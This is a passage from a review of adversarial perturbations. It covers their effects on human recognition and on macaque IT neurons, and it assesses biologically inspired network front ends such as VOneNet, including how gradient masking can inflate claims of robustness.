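If people's resistance to adversarial images depends on the network used as a stand-in for human vision, a better stand-in should reveal more weaknesses. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested this with robustly trained networks in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They were motivated partly by evidence that monkey neurons are unexpectedly sensitive to perturbations computed on such networks.

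The experiment had 119 participants, recruited online. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank grey screen for another 200, and then nine buttons: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. No mask interrupted processing, and participants could take as long as they liked to answer. Random guessing would be correct about 11% of the time.

The perturbations came from four versions of ResNet-50, one trained normally and three trained adversarially with l2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The researchers ran PGD on each network in two ways. In the disruption experiment, they changed the image to make the network classify it as anything other than the correct category. In the targeted experiment, they changed the image to make the network classify it as one particular wrong category, and repeated this for all eight wrong categories. They tried a range of l2 budgets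 and concentrated on those up to 30, because they had found that random changes of that size don't disturb human recognition.

Perturbations from the standard network had little effect on people, as in earlier work. But with perturbations from the network trained with a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original category at an l2 budget of 30. In the targeted experiment, about 60% of answers named the category the researchers had chosen in advance. Blending in part of a real photograph from the target category at the same budget had no measurable effect.

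Disruption was about the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so it doesn't depend on a very brief glimpse. Targeting still worked 55% of the time on miscellaneous pictures from the internet and social media. The choice of stand-in network mattered more. The network trained with a budget of 1 was a worse guide to human vision, and the one trained with a budget of 10 needed larger changes to cause the same disruption. Networks trained against l∞ attacks were also much less effective at moving people to a chosen category.

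Gaziv and colleagues also tried to correct for the unequal attack. They couldn't use a white-box attack on people, so they used a transfer attack on the networks. They trained a second copy of each network from a different random starting point and tested it on the images designed for the first. People needed about twice as large a perturbation as the second robustly trained network to be disrupted to the same degree.

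This comparison is much fairer than the usual one, but it still favours people. The second network had the same architecture and training images as the attacked network, while human observers shared neither. Some of the twofold difference may therefore reflect imperfect transfer rather than greater human robustness. Gaziv and colleagues treat their estimates of human susceptibility as lower bounds, because a more accurate model of human vision might yield smaller perturbations that work.

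### Is the person wrong, or has the picture changed?

An l2 budget of 30 is large compared with those of the attacks described earlier, and it allows plainly visible changes. It is about five times the largest l2 change that an l∞ attack at 4/255 permits. Spread evenly over the image, it comes to about 20/255 per value. PGD could also concentrate the change and turn 300 pixels from black to white, since they have 900 colour values and √900 is 30.

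The size of the perturbations can't be the whole explanation, though. Veerabadran and colleagues' perturbations of 16/255 were nearly as large per value and rarely changed what people called the object. What a perturbation depicts evidently matters more. A robustly trained network has learned to ignore many of the faint patterns that change a standard network's answer, so changing its answer probably requires something closer to the visible features of another animal. If a perturbation gives a photographed dog the claws and shell of a crab, someone who answers "crab" hasn't obviously made a mistake.

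One can still argue that people have been fooled. Gaziv and colleagues report that two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart in l2 distance, so a change of 30 leaves an image much closer to the original than to a typical photograph of anything else. Random noise of the same size does not impair recognition. Researchers who test networks usually assume that a small perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged, and count any other answer as an error. If people are judged by the same rule, about 90% of their answers with changes of this size were errors, and human vision is far less stable than most researchers had supposed.

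That argument holds only if the rule is sound. Elsayed and colleagues adopted the rule because people with unlimited time generally still gave the altered images their original labels. They noted that anyone trying to fool people who have no time limit would need another way to establish what an image really shows. Gaziv and colleagues had no such check. Their longest exposure was 800 milliseconds, and participants had to give a single answer, so nobody could report seeing a dog with parts of a crab, or a dog that someone had tampered with.

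Another of their results supports the view that the picture itself has changed. When they started from random noise, people named the chosen category 70% of the time, more often than when they started from a photograph. Random noise contains no animal to misidentify, so the procedure had drawn one, though for some categories the drawing was often unconvincing. It may do much the same to a photograph, drawing a new animal over the old one within the limit on how much the image can change.

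For budgets around 30, it therefore seems more natural to say that the picture has acquired features of another object than that the viewer has been fooled. The experiment still matters because it shows that pixel distance is a poor guide to how much an image has changed for a person. But it doesn't show that people share the weakness that made adversarial examples famous, in which a change nobody can see produces a confident wrong answer. The closest human equivalent found so far is the 52% preference at 2/255.

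The same uncertainty can affect tests of networks. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) concerns a defence that combines predictions made from several versions of an image at different resolutions. It reports that when perturbations within an l∞ budget of 8/255 defeated the defence, they fairly often changed what the researchers themselves saw in a similar way. This was an informal observation on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, not a controlled experiment. If it is right, standard tests count some answers as failures when a person would have given the same answer.

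### Which people, and which networks?

Gaziv and colleagues pooled many people's answers, and list as an open question which perturbations work on everyone and which only on some. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) studies differences between people using handwritten digits. The researchers generated 20,000 images that networks were uncertain about or classified differently, and asked 400 people to name the digit. After excluding 154 people who failed attention checks, they had 116,715 answers, which they used to build a collection of digits that people read differently. A network's uncertainty can therefore help researchers find images that people disagree about. Because these images were generated to be ambiguous, the experiment doesn't show whether small changes to a clear photograph would divide people in the same way.

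A more serious limit is that Gaziv and colleagues' success doesn't establish that robustly trained networks closely match human vision. Reznik and colleagues argue that perturbations can carry over to people even if a network matches human vision only in part. An attacker needs to find only some changes that affect both the network and a person, whereas a good model of human vision would also have to predict which changes people ignore. When Reznik and colleagues made images on which robustly trained networks disagreed, each network predicted people's choices at about chance level.

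## Adversarial attacks on neurons in the monkey visual cortex

The experiments on people measured only their answers, and an answer can stay the same while activity in the brain changes a lot. Electrodes in a monkey's visual cortex give a finer measure, because researchers can compare neurons' responses to a photograph and to a slightly altered copy even if the monkey couldn't tell the two apart. Most of this work records from IT, the last stage of the ventral stream.

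Researchers have to compute the perturbations on a network, as they do for people. But in monkeys they can first fit that network to the responses of the neurons they want to attack, then test how well the perturbations work on those same neurons.

### An early attempt on face neurons

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, recorded from two monkeys' face patches, which are regions of IT whose neurons respond much more strongly to faces than to other objects. The researchers wanted to alter photographs of human faces until the neurons responded as they do to monkey faces.

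They fitted a standard network, ResNet-101, to 22 neurons in one of the monkeys, using about a thousand pictures of objects. The fitted network explained about 40% of the variation in the neurons' responses to new pictures. The researchers then altered each human face until the network predicted the pattern of responses typical of monkey faces. To judge the result, they trained a classifier to tell human from monkey faces using only the recorded responses. It was about 98% accurate on unaltered faces.

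At the largest change tested, the classifier labelled 19% of the altered human faces as monkey faces. An image generator trained to turn human faces into monkey faces did about as well, at 21%. However, turning the generator's changes upside down still gave 16%, so its result is weak evidence of a targeted effect. People were affected more than the neurons, labelling 64% of the images designed with the fitted network as monkeys even though they had ample time to look.

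All of these changes were large, with l2 sizes of about 21 to 43. Yuan and colleagues also tried perturbations computed on 14 networks that they had not fitted to neurons, and these had almost no effect on neurons or people. The networks themselves gave the wrong answer half the time at an l2 change about 19 times smaller than people needed. Yuan and colleagues accept that this ratio is probably too high, since the best attack is much easier to find for a network than for a brain.

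### Six days of recording and refitting

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, asked whether IT neurons react to the much smaller changes that engineers study. They recorded from sites in a monkey's IT, where a site is the place that one electrode records from and usually includes several neurons. They improved their attack from day to day in a loop:

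1. They took a robustly trained ResNet-50 and added a linear map from one of its later layers, which gave the network one output for each recorded site. The map's weights were random at first.
2. For each site, they ran PGD on a set of ImageNet photographs to find the perturbations that would change the site's predicted response the most, whether up or down.
3. They showed the monkey the original and altered photographs in shuffled order, each for 100 milliseconds followed by 100 milliseconds of grey. They counted the spikes at each site between 70 and 170 milliseconds after an image appeared.
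4. They trained the whole network on these responses, and repeated the process the next day with new photographs.

The loop ran for six days. At an l2 budget of 1, the perturbations changed the sites' responses 2.7 times as much on the sixth day as on the second. Random noise of the same size had a much smaller effect, as did blending in a little of another photograph. This may be why neuroscientists had not expected IT to react to such small changes in an image.

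Neurons respond less to an image that was shown recently, which could be mistaken for an effect of the perturbation. This is unlikely to explain the results, because an average of 25 minutes passed between a photograph and its altered copy.

### How sensitive the sites were

Guo and colleagues define the sensitivity of a site as

s(ε) = E over x [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of | r(x) − r(x + δ) | ] / σ

where r is the site's response and σ is the standard deviation of its responses across many unaltered photographs. If a site's responses normally vary with a standard deviation of 40 spikes per second, and the worst perturbations change them by 60 on average, its sensitivity is 1.5. Dividing by σ makes it possible to compare a site with a unit in a network, whose output has no natural scale.

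Units in the last layer before classification in a standard ResNet-50 changed by more than ten times their normal spread. The 21 IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than these units, but units in two robustly trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites.

If anything, this comparison favours the brain. The researchers used white-box attacks on the networks and kept the best of 100 runs of PGD. They had to design the attacks on the IT sites using only the fitted network, so the sites' measured sensitivity is a lower bound, as it was in the transfer attacks on people.

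The way Guo and colleagues handled noise also lowered their estimate. A site gives slightly different responses to the same image each time, and averaging the absolute differences would count this variation as sensitivity. They instead counted a change as positive if it went in the direction the previous day's network had predicted, and negative if it went the other way. A wrong prediction about direction therefore reduced the estimate.

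Every site responded more strongly as the perturbation budget rose from 1 to 10, so the high average didn't come from a few unusual sites. For three sites, the researchers repeated the measurement on 100 photographs, showing each one more times, and most photographs followed the same pattern. The sites therefore seem vulnerable to perturbations of almost any photograph.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the case for copying the brain's representations to gain robustness may not be well founded. If a network's units behaved exactly like these IT sites, they would individually be no more stable than the units of existing adversarially trained networks. The network might still recognise objects more reliably, because recognition depends on how a system combines its units.

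### Overriding a site's preferences

Guo and colleagues used responses to unaltered photographs to find the ImageNet categories that each IT site responded to most and least. They then altered photographs from the category a site responded to least, to raise the site's response. For example, they altered photographs of dogs for a site that responded weakly to dogs.

At an l2 budget of 10, the altered photographs drove 17 sites to an average of about 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for unaltered photographs from the sites' preferred categories. On average, a budget of about 4 was enough to match the response to preferred photographs. The altered photographs usually did not look like members of the preferred category.

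Neuroscientists have long described IT neurons by the objects they respond to, such as faces or hands. These results indicate that a site's preference can disappear after a small, well-chosen change to the image, though they don't show that such descriptions are wrong for ordinary photographs.

At a budget of 1, the change has a smaller l2 size than turning a single pixel from black to white (√3, or about 1.73). Guo and colleagues showed online participants two images in quick succession and asked if they were identical. When the images differed only by a perturbation of this size, people were right 51% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They were right 97.4% of the time when the two photographs were completely different, so they were paying attention. But the test is evidence of invisibility only for a budget of 1. Reaching 310 spikes per second required a budget of 10,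 or between 6/255 and 7/255 per value if spread evenly, which some people might notice.

### Steering several sites at once

A perturbation that changes one site might also disturb the rest of IT. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, tried to change a group of sites in a chosen way without other effects. They ran six experiments in three monkeys, typically with about ten sites in each.

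With n sites, the responses to an image form a list of n numbers, or a point in an n-dimensional space. A perturbation moves this point by

Δ = r(x + δ) − r(x)

The researchers choose a direction û of length 1 in this space, for example "raise sites 2 and 5 equally and leave the others alone". The intended effect is Δ · û, the distance moved along û. The side effect is the length of the remaining movement, at right angles to û, divided by √(n − 1) so that it doesn't grow simply with the number of sites. They rescale the responses so that one unit of distance is one standard deviation of normal activity. Four standard deviations cover roughly the whole range of responses to ordinary photographs.

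Each experiment took two days. On the first, the researchers recorded responses to more than 10,000 photographs and fitted a robustly trained ResNet-50 to them overnight. They then searched for perturbations of new photographs that would produce a large intended effect, heavily penalising any whose predicted side effect went over a set limit. On the second day, they showed the monkey the perturbed photographs.

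In one experiment, the researchers targeted single sites. One site's responses ranged from 54 to 294 spikes per second for the original photographs and averaged 514 for the altered ones, while responses at the other sites changed little. In four experiments with more complex targets, responses shifted in the intended direction by an average of 2.7 standard deviations, about two and a half times the side effect.

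That average may overstate what is possible in a typical direction. In three of the four experiments, Gaziv and colleagues tested the eight directions with the largest predicted shifts and the two with the smallest, rather than a random sample. They also focused on raising activity, because early work suggested that lowering it was harder.

The fitted network generally ranked the directions correctly by how far the sites could move, but it overestimated the distance and underestimated the side effects. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that monkeys' brains may differ in ways that no single network captures, that the network may be a poor model of IT, or that the fitting may have been inaccurate. To test the third explanation, they replaced the monkey with units from the network itself, so that only the fitting could go wrong. The ratio of intended effect to side effect was still five times lower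 than predicted, even when they fitted with as many images as ImageNet contains. Imperfect fitting could therefore explain much of the shortfall, and the true sensitivity of IT may again be higher than measured.

### Why good predictions can give poor control

Guo's and Gaziv's teams started from robustly trained networks, while Yuan and colleagues started from a standard one. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether this choice matters. They fitted a standard ResNet-50 and a robustly trained one to sites in the face patches of two monkeys. The two networks predicted responses to new photographs about equally well.

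Prince and colleagues then chose the five most reliable sites in each monkey and made series of 11 images from each of ten photographs. They designed each series to raise or lower a site's response in even steps. In the first monkey, the correlation between intended and actual responses was 0.855 for the robustly trained network and 0.470 for the standard one. In the second, the correlations were 0.711 and 0.308. The robustly trained network mainly changed the contours of faces, while the standard one changed local texture such as hair and fur. They also made images for which one network predicted a strong response and the other a weak one. Only the robustly trained network's predictions correlated positively with the recordings.

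The group published a fuller study in 2026, which Reznik and colleagues cite as evidence that robustly trained networks give stronger control over neurons. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) report in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* that the group also found that networks that failed at control tended to add fine detail that had little effect on neurons, though some could still predict which images made by other networks would control the neurons.

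Wang and colleagues explain this with a simple linear model, which predicts a response from a weighted sum of image features. If a feature hardly varies between natural photographs, a badly wrong weight barely affects the predictions, so fitting does little to correct it. But to control the response, researchers change each feature in proportion to its weight, so the wrong weight can dominate the change.

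Suppose a neuron responds only to feature a, but the fitted model is a + 5b. Across natural photographs, a and b vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. The 5b term typically adds an error of only about 0.05, so the model's predictions correlate almost perfectly with the neuron's responses. A step of length 1 in the direction of the weights (1, 5) raises the model's prediction by √26, or about 5.1, but raises a, and therefore the neuron's response, by only 1/√26, or about 0.2. The model overestimates the step's effect on the neuron by a factor of 26.

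Models of the human brain can also predict responses well without being stable. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) fitted networks to brain scans of four people, using areas that respond mainly to faces, bodies or scenes. The standard networks predicted the scans about equally well, but small perturbations to the images changed their predictions drastically, and a perturbation computed on one standard network had little effect on the others. Robustly trained networks were more stable, and their perturbations carried over better to other models. Larger perturbations, computed on a robustly trained network to increase the predicted response of the face area, made images look more face-like.

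These tests involved no new brain recordings. McNeal and Ratan Murty assume that a change people can't see should barely affect a brain area, and treat a model's sensitivity to such changes as a fault. Guo and colleagues' recordings weaken that assumption, at least for small groups of neurons. The standard networks are still probably too sensitive, since units in the standard ResNet-50 reacted about ten times as strongly as IT sites, but the most stable model isn't necessarily the most accurate. The images from the robustly trained networks are best seen as predictions to test in a scanner.

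### How perception could stay stable

IT sites change their responses at l2 budgets of 1 to 10, while changing most people's answers about an object took a budget of about 30, even with robustly trained networks. Part of this gap may arise because a spike count can rise slightly, whereas a person naming an animal either changes the answer or doesn't. When people were forced to choose between two altered photographs, they showed a slight bias at 2/255, an l2 change of at most about 3. Guo and colleagues raise the possibility that primate recognition is less robust than it seems.

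Activity in IT can affect what an animal reports. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025), electrical stimulation of high-level visual cortex, at sites chosen with the help of a model, changed two monkeys' choices in a recognition task. If perception is more stable than individual IT sites, something must keep most small changes in IT from altering perception.

One possible explanation is that later brain areas combine signals from many neurons, which would protect perception against an attack on a single site. If an area averaged 1,000 sites equally, and a perturbation moved one of them by 3 standard deviations, the average would move by only 0.003 of a site's standard deviation. However, an attacker who knew how the area combined the sites could push all 1,000 slightly in the same direction, and the small changes would add up as they do in a linear unit.

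The recordings support only part of this explanation. Gaziv and colleagues measured small side effects among about ten sites, but IT has roughly ten million neurons, and nobody knows what happened in the rest. Yuan and colleagues came closer to attacking a combined signal, because they tried to change the pattern across many face neurons. Their attack needed much larger changes to the image and usually failed. But they used a standard network and did not refit it daily, so the attack may have failed because it was weak rather than because the population is robust.

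Repeated glances might also help, because people and monkeys normally move their eyes several times a second, and a perturbation that works for one view may not work for the next. Gaziv and colleagues found that side effects pointed in different directions for different images, so averaging over five to ten images nearly doubled the ratio of intended effect to side effect. If later areas average over a second or two, accidental changes would partly cancel, but the intended change would survive if the attacker altered every view to push in the same direction. The researchers did this with sequences of crops from ordinary smartphone photographs, and the shift was about as large as with single images. They haven't tested whether eye movements weaken a perturbation designed for only one view.

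Later processing could also correct the error or ignore it. Guo and colleagues suggest an unknown error-correction mechanism, either across the IT population or in an area that receives its output. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that many different states of IT may produce much the same percept. Both ideas are conjectures. Some indirect evidence comes from *How does the macaque brain detect optogenetic perturbation of inferotemporal neurons?*, in which monkeys were trained to report when light activated neurons in their IT. They detected the stimulation better with some pictures than others, and worst with no picture. The effect of a change in IT therefore depends on what the animal is seeing, but it isn't clear whether IT weakens the change or later areas fail to detect it.

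To settle the matter, researchers would have to record from neurons and test perception in the same animals with the same images. In the experiments with small perturbations, the monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a fixed point, and any tests of perception used people. Gaziv and colleagues judged by eye that the changes to their photographs were nearly imperceptible, without testing observers.

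The samples are also small. Guo and colleagues describe recordings from one monkey, Prince and colleagues used two, and Gaziv and colleagues used three. Most sites combine several neurons, so opposite changes in neighbouring neurons could cancel out and make a site look more stable than its neurons. Gaziv and colleagues also chose sites that responded reliably, which may not be typical of IT. Guo's and Gaziv's teams usually showed images for only 100 milliseconds and stopped counting spikes 170 milliseconds after an image appeared, so they would have missed any correction that reached IT later.

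## Networks with built-in models of the retina and early visual cortex

Guo and colleagues' recordings suggest that a faithful copy of IT would not be especially robust, at least at individual recording sites. Other researchers have copied the early stages of the visual system: the retina, the thalamus (which relays signals from the retina to the cortex) and V1. After decades of study, physiologists can describe many of the cells in these stages with short equations. Engineers can build these equations into the first layers of a network and train only the later layers. This requires no new recordings, unlike methods that train a network to match recorded brain activity.

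### How VOneNet works

Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) introduced the best-known design of this kind, a convolutional neural network (CNN) called VOneNet, in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs*. They began by comparing 30 networks trained on ImageNet. The better a network predicted the responses of 102 neurons in macaque V1, the more accurate it was under very small white-box attacks, with a correlation of 0.85. This correlation doesn't show that resembling V1 makes a network robust, so they tested the idea by building networks with a model of V1 at the front.

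The model replaces the first few layers of an ordinary convolutional network and has three stages. The first is a bank of Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a small patch of light and dark stripes that fades out towards its edges:

g(u, v) = exp( −u²/2a² − v²/2b² ) · cos( 2πfu + φ )

Here u and v are distances from the centre of the patch, across and along the stripes. The values a and b set the patch's size and shape, f sets how closely the stripes are packed, and φ shifts them sideways. The network multiplies the pixel values by g and sums the results, which gives a large output where the image has an edge or stripes of matching orientation and spacing. VOneNet applies 512 filters at each of 56 × 56 positions. The researchers drew the filters' orientations, spacings and sizes at random from distributions measured in macaques, and training never changes the filters.

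The second stage imitates two types of V1 cell. Half of the filters feed simple cells, which keep positive outputs and set negative ones to zero, so their response depends on where the light and dark sides of an edge fall. The other half feed complex cells, each of which combines the squared outputs of two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart. If a striped pattern produces outputs of cos θ and sin θ from the two filters, where θ depends on the pattern's position, the squares always add up to 1. The complex cell therefore responds equally strongly when the pattern shifts sideways.

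The third stage adds noise to imitate the variation in real neurons' responses to the same image. The variance of a neuron's spike count is roughly equal to its mean. Dapello and colleagues therefore scaled the model's responses to average 0.324 spikes, the average for V1 neurons over 25 milliseconds, and added noise with a variance equal to the response. At the average response, the noise has a standard deviation of √0.324, or about 0.57 spikes, which is larger than the response itself. The noise stays on during both training and use.

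A small trained layer then compresses the 512 channels and passes them to the rest of the network, which learns from labelled photographs. The researchers built versions from ResNet-50, CORnet-S and AlexNet, an older convolutional network.

### What VOneNet gained in 2020

Dapello and colleagues attacked the networks with PGD, using l∞ budgets from 1/1020 to 1/255, l2 budgets from 0.15 to 0.6, and l1 budgets (limits on the sum of the absolute changes) from 40 to 160. All of these are tiny. The l∞ budgets allow a change of at most one colour level, and the smallest allows a quarter of a level, which an ordinary image file can't store. The common ImageNet l∞ budget of 4/255 is four to sixteen times as large.

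The table shows the percentage of images that each of four versions of ResNet-50 labelled correctly. The corrupted images come from Hendrycks and Dietterich's test set, and the last column is an average over the attacks.

| | Clean | Corrupted | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 75.6 | 38.8 | 16.4 |
| Robustly trained at 4/255 | 62.4 | 32.3 | 52.3 |
| Trained on noisy and restyled images | 74.1 | 52.6 | 17.3 |
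| VOneNet | 71.7 | 40.0 | 51.1 |

VOneNet gained almost 35 percentage points under attack and lost about 4 on clean images. The result attracted attention because VOneNet nearly matched the robustly trained network without the extra computation that adversarial training requires. But it gained only 1.2 points on corrupted images, far less than the network trained on noisy and restyled images. Dapello and colleagues reported that VOneNet beat both alternatives, which is true of the average of the last two columns, but the model of V1 contributed little to that average through corruptions. The average also depends on the attack sizes chosen, because the robustly trained network had been trained to resist much larger attacks than those in the test.

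To find out which parts mattered, the researchers removed or altered one part at a time and retrained the network. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the complete VOneNet:

| Change to the V1 model | Clean | Corrupted | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter settings drawn evenly, ignoring the macaque distributions | −0.5 | −1.1 | +0.4 |
| No filters for fine detail | −4.7 | +1.9 | −3.8 |
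| No filters for coarse detail | +0.1 | −0.7 | −1.6 |
| No complex cells | +0.8 | +0.6 | −4.5 |
| No simple cells | −2.1 | −4.8 | −2.0 |
| No noise | +2.6 | +1.5 | −30.6 |

Without noise, VOneNet was only about 4 points more accurate under attack than a standard ResNet-50. Adding the same kind of noise to a standard ResNet-50 after its first block gave less than half of VOneNet's total improvement. The filters and the noise evidently worked better together than separately.

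The table also shows that protection against attacks and against corruptions came from different parts of VOneNet. Noise and filters for fine detail helped against attacks but slightly reduced accuracy on corrupted images. Simple cells helped most against corruptions. A designer who wants a network to handle fog and sensor noise might therefore leave out the part that helped most against attacks.

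### Adding a retina and thalamus

Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024) made roughly that choice in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*. They removed the noise from the V1 model and put a model of the retina and thalamus in front of it. They call the combination an EVNet (Early Vision Network).

The new front end first adjusts for the light level. It subtracts the average brightness of the surrounding area from each value and divides the result by that average. If a patch has a value of 60 and its surroundings average 50, the output is (60 − 50)/50 = 0.2. At half the light, the values become 30 and 25, and the output is still 0.2.

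The next filters imitate two kinds of retinal cell. They compare a small centre with a wider surround, which makes spots and edges stand out from uniform areas. Midget cells compare colours, such as red with green, while parasol cells respond only to light and dark. For parasol cells, the front end also divides each response by 0.3 plus the local contrast, which boosts faint patterns relative to strong ones. The filter sizes come from measurements of real cells, and none of the settings change during training.

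Piper and colleagues tested the design on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, with the usual fifteen corruptions at five strengths. Averaged over the corruptions, a ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50) classified 22.0% of the images correctly. Adding the V1 model alone raised this to 24.3%, adding the retina and thalamus alone raised it to 24.7%, and adding both raised it to 26.0%. Another network, VGG16, improved from 16.8% to 20.4% with both. Accuracy on clean images fell by about 2 points in each case.

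The improvements from the two front ends therefore add up, but they are modest. Piper and colleagues report an 18% gain for ResNet-18, but this is relative to its starting accuracy and amounts to 4 percentage points. The network still misclassified three quarters of the corrupted images. They didn't test any attacks, so the results don't show whether the front ends improve adversarial robustness.

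### Several fixations and scales

People see fine detail only near the point they are looking at, and they move their eyes to inspect the rest of a scene. In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020) tested two ways to build something similar into a neural network.

The "retinal fixations" model resamples the image densely around a chosen point and more sparsely further away, as the light-sensitive cells of the retina do. The "cortical fixations" model takes four square crops centred on the point, 40, 80, 160 and 240 pixels wide, and reduces the larger three to 40 by 40. The smallest crop keeps fine detail, and the largest gives a blurred view of the surroundings. Each crop goes to its own branch of the network, and a final layer combines the branches. Both models process each image at five points and average the results.

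Averaging over five views might help even without any biology, so Reddy and colleagues included a control network that averaged over five ordinary crops. On clean ImageNet images, the control was 61.3% accurate, compared with 62.9% for the network with retinal fixations and 56.3% for the one with cortical fixations.

Both designs were up to 30 percentage points more accurate under attack than the control and a standard network at l∞ budgets of 0.02 (about 5/255) or less. The improvement varied a lot between attacks and datasets, and mostly disappeared at larger budgets. Much of the testing used only ten visually distinct ImageNet classes. In one such test, an attack counted as successful only if it pushed the right answer out of the network's top three. Even by this lenient standard, accuracy with retinal fixations fell from 84% at a budget of 0.005 to 24% at 0.02.

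Resampling the whole image evenly made the network slightly less robust, so the robustness gain seems to come from the uneven sampling. Reddy and colleagues speculate that uneven sampling teaches the network to rely on larger features. For the cortical model, blurring explained part of the gain, and combining several scales seemed to explain the rest.

### Why an attack can fail on a vulnerable network

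A network can score well under adversarial attack by hiding its gradients, but this doesn't help it on corrupted images, because corruptions such as fog aren't computed from the gradients. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) explains that gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients are not useful for finding adversarial examples. The adversarial examples still exist, and a slightly different attack will often find them. Several features borrowed from biology can cause gradient masking.

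One of them is noise. If a network adds fresh noise every time it processes an image, the gradient also changes each time. PGD may then follow the noise, taking steps that largely cancel out. The remedy is to compute the gradient several times for the same image and average the results:

ĝ = (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y, nᵢ)

where nᵢ is the noise in the i-th run. The useful part of the gradient is the same in every run, while the random part shrinks in proportion to √k. Suppose the random part is ten times as large as the useful part. After 10 runs it is still about three times as large, and after 400 runs it is half as large. An evaluation that averages too few runs can therefore mistake a noisy gradient for a robust network. Noise can also give real protection, because the attacker has to find a change that works for most draws of the noise. Averaging the gradients helps to separate this protection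 from a mere failure of the search.

Stages that aren't smooth cause a different problem. Suppose a network first rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels. Nudging a pixel usually changes nothing, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD can't use it to find an attack. But a change that moves the pixel across a rounding threshold still alters the input to the rest of the network. To test such a defence properly, an evaluator computes gradients with a smooth approximation of the rounding, then checks the resulting image on the real network.

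Even a fully differentiable front end can mask gradients. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes one with no biological inspiration. A combination of gradient attacks lowered accuracy only from 95.2% to 92.4%, but an attack that bypassed the front end when computing gradients lowered it almost to zero. Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients, did poorly against random combinations of such models. An adaptive evaluation therefore uses knowledge of how the particular defence works to find an attack that gets around it.

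Some simpler checks can reveal masking. Accuracy should fall to zero if the budget is large enough, and attacks with many steps should do at least as much damage as attacks with one. White-box attacks should also beat transfer attacks. A defence that fails any of these checks is suspect, although passing them all doesn't prove it is robust.

### Which gains have survived

Dapello and colleagues knew about these problems, so they averaged ten gradients at every step of PGD and confirmed that larger perturbations eventually reduced VOneNet's accuracy to zero. They also switched off the noise in a trained VOneNet during both the attack and the test, so that randomness could not interfere with PGD. More than half of the improvement remained. This is good evidence that training with noise had made the later layers more stable, at least against very small changes.

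Su and Kempe (2023) tested the V1 model at a larger attack budget in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*. They put it in front of a small network, trained the combined network on CIFAR-10, and attacked it at 8/255, the usual budget for that dataset, again averaging ten gradients per step. Its accuracy was 9.5%, about chance for ten classes, while a robustly trained network of similar size scored 31.5% under the same attack. The V1 model still helped a little, since a network without it scored zero, but it fell well short of adversarial training, which it had nearly matched in the results Dapello and colleagues reported.

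Under AutoAttack, however, the V1 model and the robustly trained network appeared about equally robust, scoring 27.6% and 26.2%. PGD had already found many more adversarial examples for the V1 model, so AutoAttack must have missed them, even though the version used was designed for networks with noise. A fair comparison uses each network's lower score, which is 9.5% for the V1 model and 26.2% for the robustly trained network. Su and Kempe's networks were much smaller than ResNet-50 and their images much smaller than ImageNet's, so their percentages don't carry over to the original VOneNet, but the results do show that its success at 1/255 doesn't imply success at larger budgets.

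Reddy and colleagues' results also passed several checks. They computed gradients through each whole model, and PGD always lowered accuracy at least as much as a one-step attack. At a budget of 0.005, images designed to fool a standard network left the retinal model with 93% accuracy, while attacking the model directly cut it to 56%. Extending some attacks from 5 steps to 20 barely changed the advantage over the control. But most of the attacks had only 5 steps, the comparison with a gradient-free attack used a single photograph, and they did not report results for AutoAttack. The gain at small budgets is probably real, though a stronger evaluation might well show it to be smaller.

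The evidence for a more recent design is much weaker. In *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) modelled the direct electrical connections between neighbouring light-sensitive cells in the retina. Each cell in their model receives light from one pixel and a current g(Vⱼ − Vᵢ) from each neighbour, where Vⱼ is the neighbour's voltage and Vᵢ is the cell's own. The currents even out small differences between neighbours, which smooths the image. The model runs for a simulated 300 milliseconds, and the peak voltages are the input to an ordinary network.

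On greyscale CIFAR-10 images, a ResNet-50 with this filter got 47.5% right under a 30-step PGD attack at a budget of 0.03, or about 8/255. Adding salt-and-pepper noise to the training images raised accuracy to 83.1%, close to that of an unprotected network on clean images. However, Yue and colleagues computed the perturbations without the filter and applied it afterwards, so the attack took no account of the defence. If it had, these results would be extraordinary for a defence that uses no adversarial training. Another warning sign is that the network trained with noise scored lower, at 75.7%, under a weaker attack with one step and half the budget.

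When Yue and colleagues later rewrote the filter so that gradients could pass through it, the attacks succeeded and the benefit disappeared. They accept that the filter probably masks the true gradient, but argue that the brain may rely on the same effect because the cortex sends no feedback to the retina. This is not a convincing account of human robustness, because an attacker doesn't need a feedback connection inside the target. The attacker only needs a good enough model of the retina to compute the gradient, and anyone with a copy of the network already has one.

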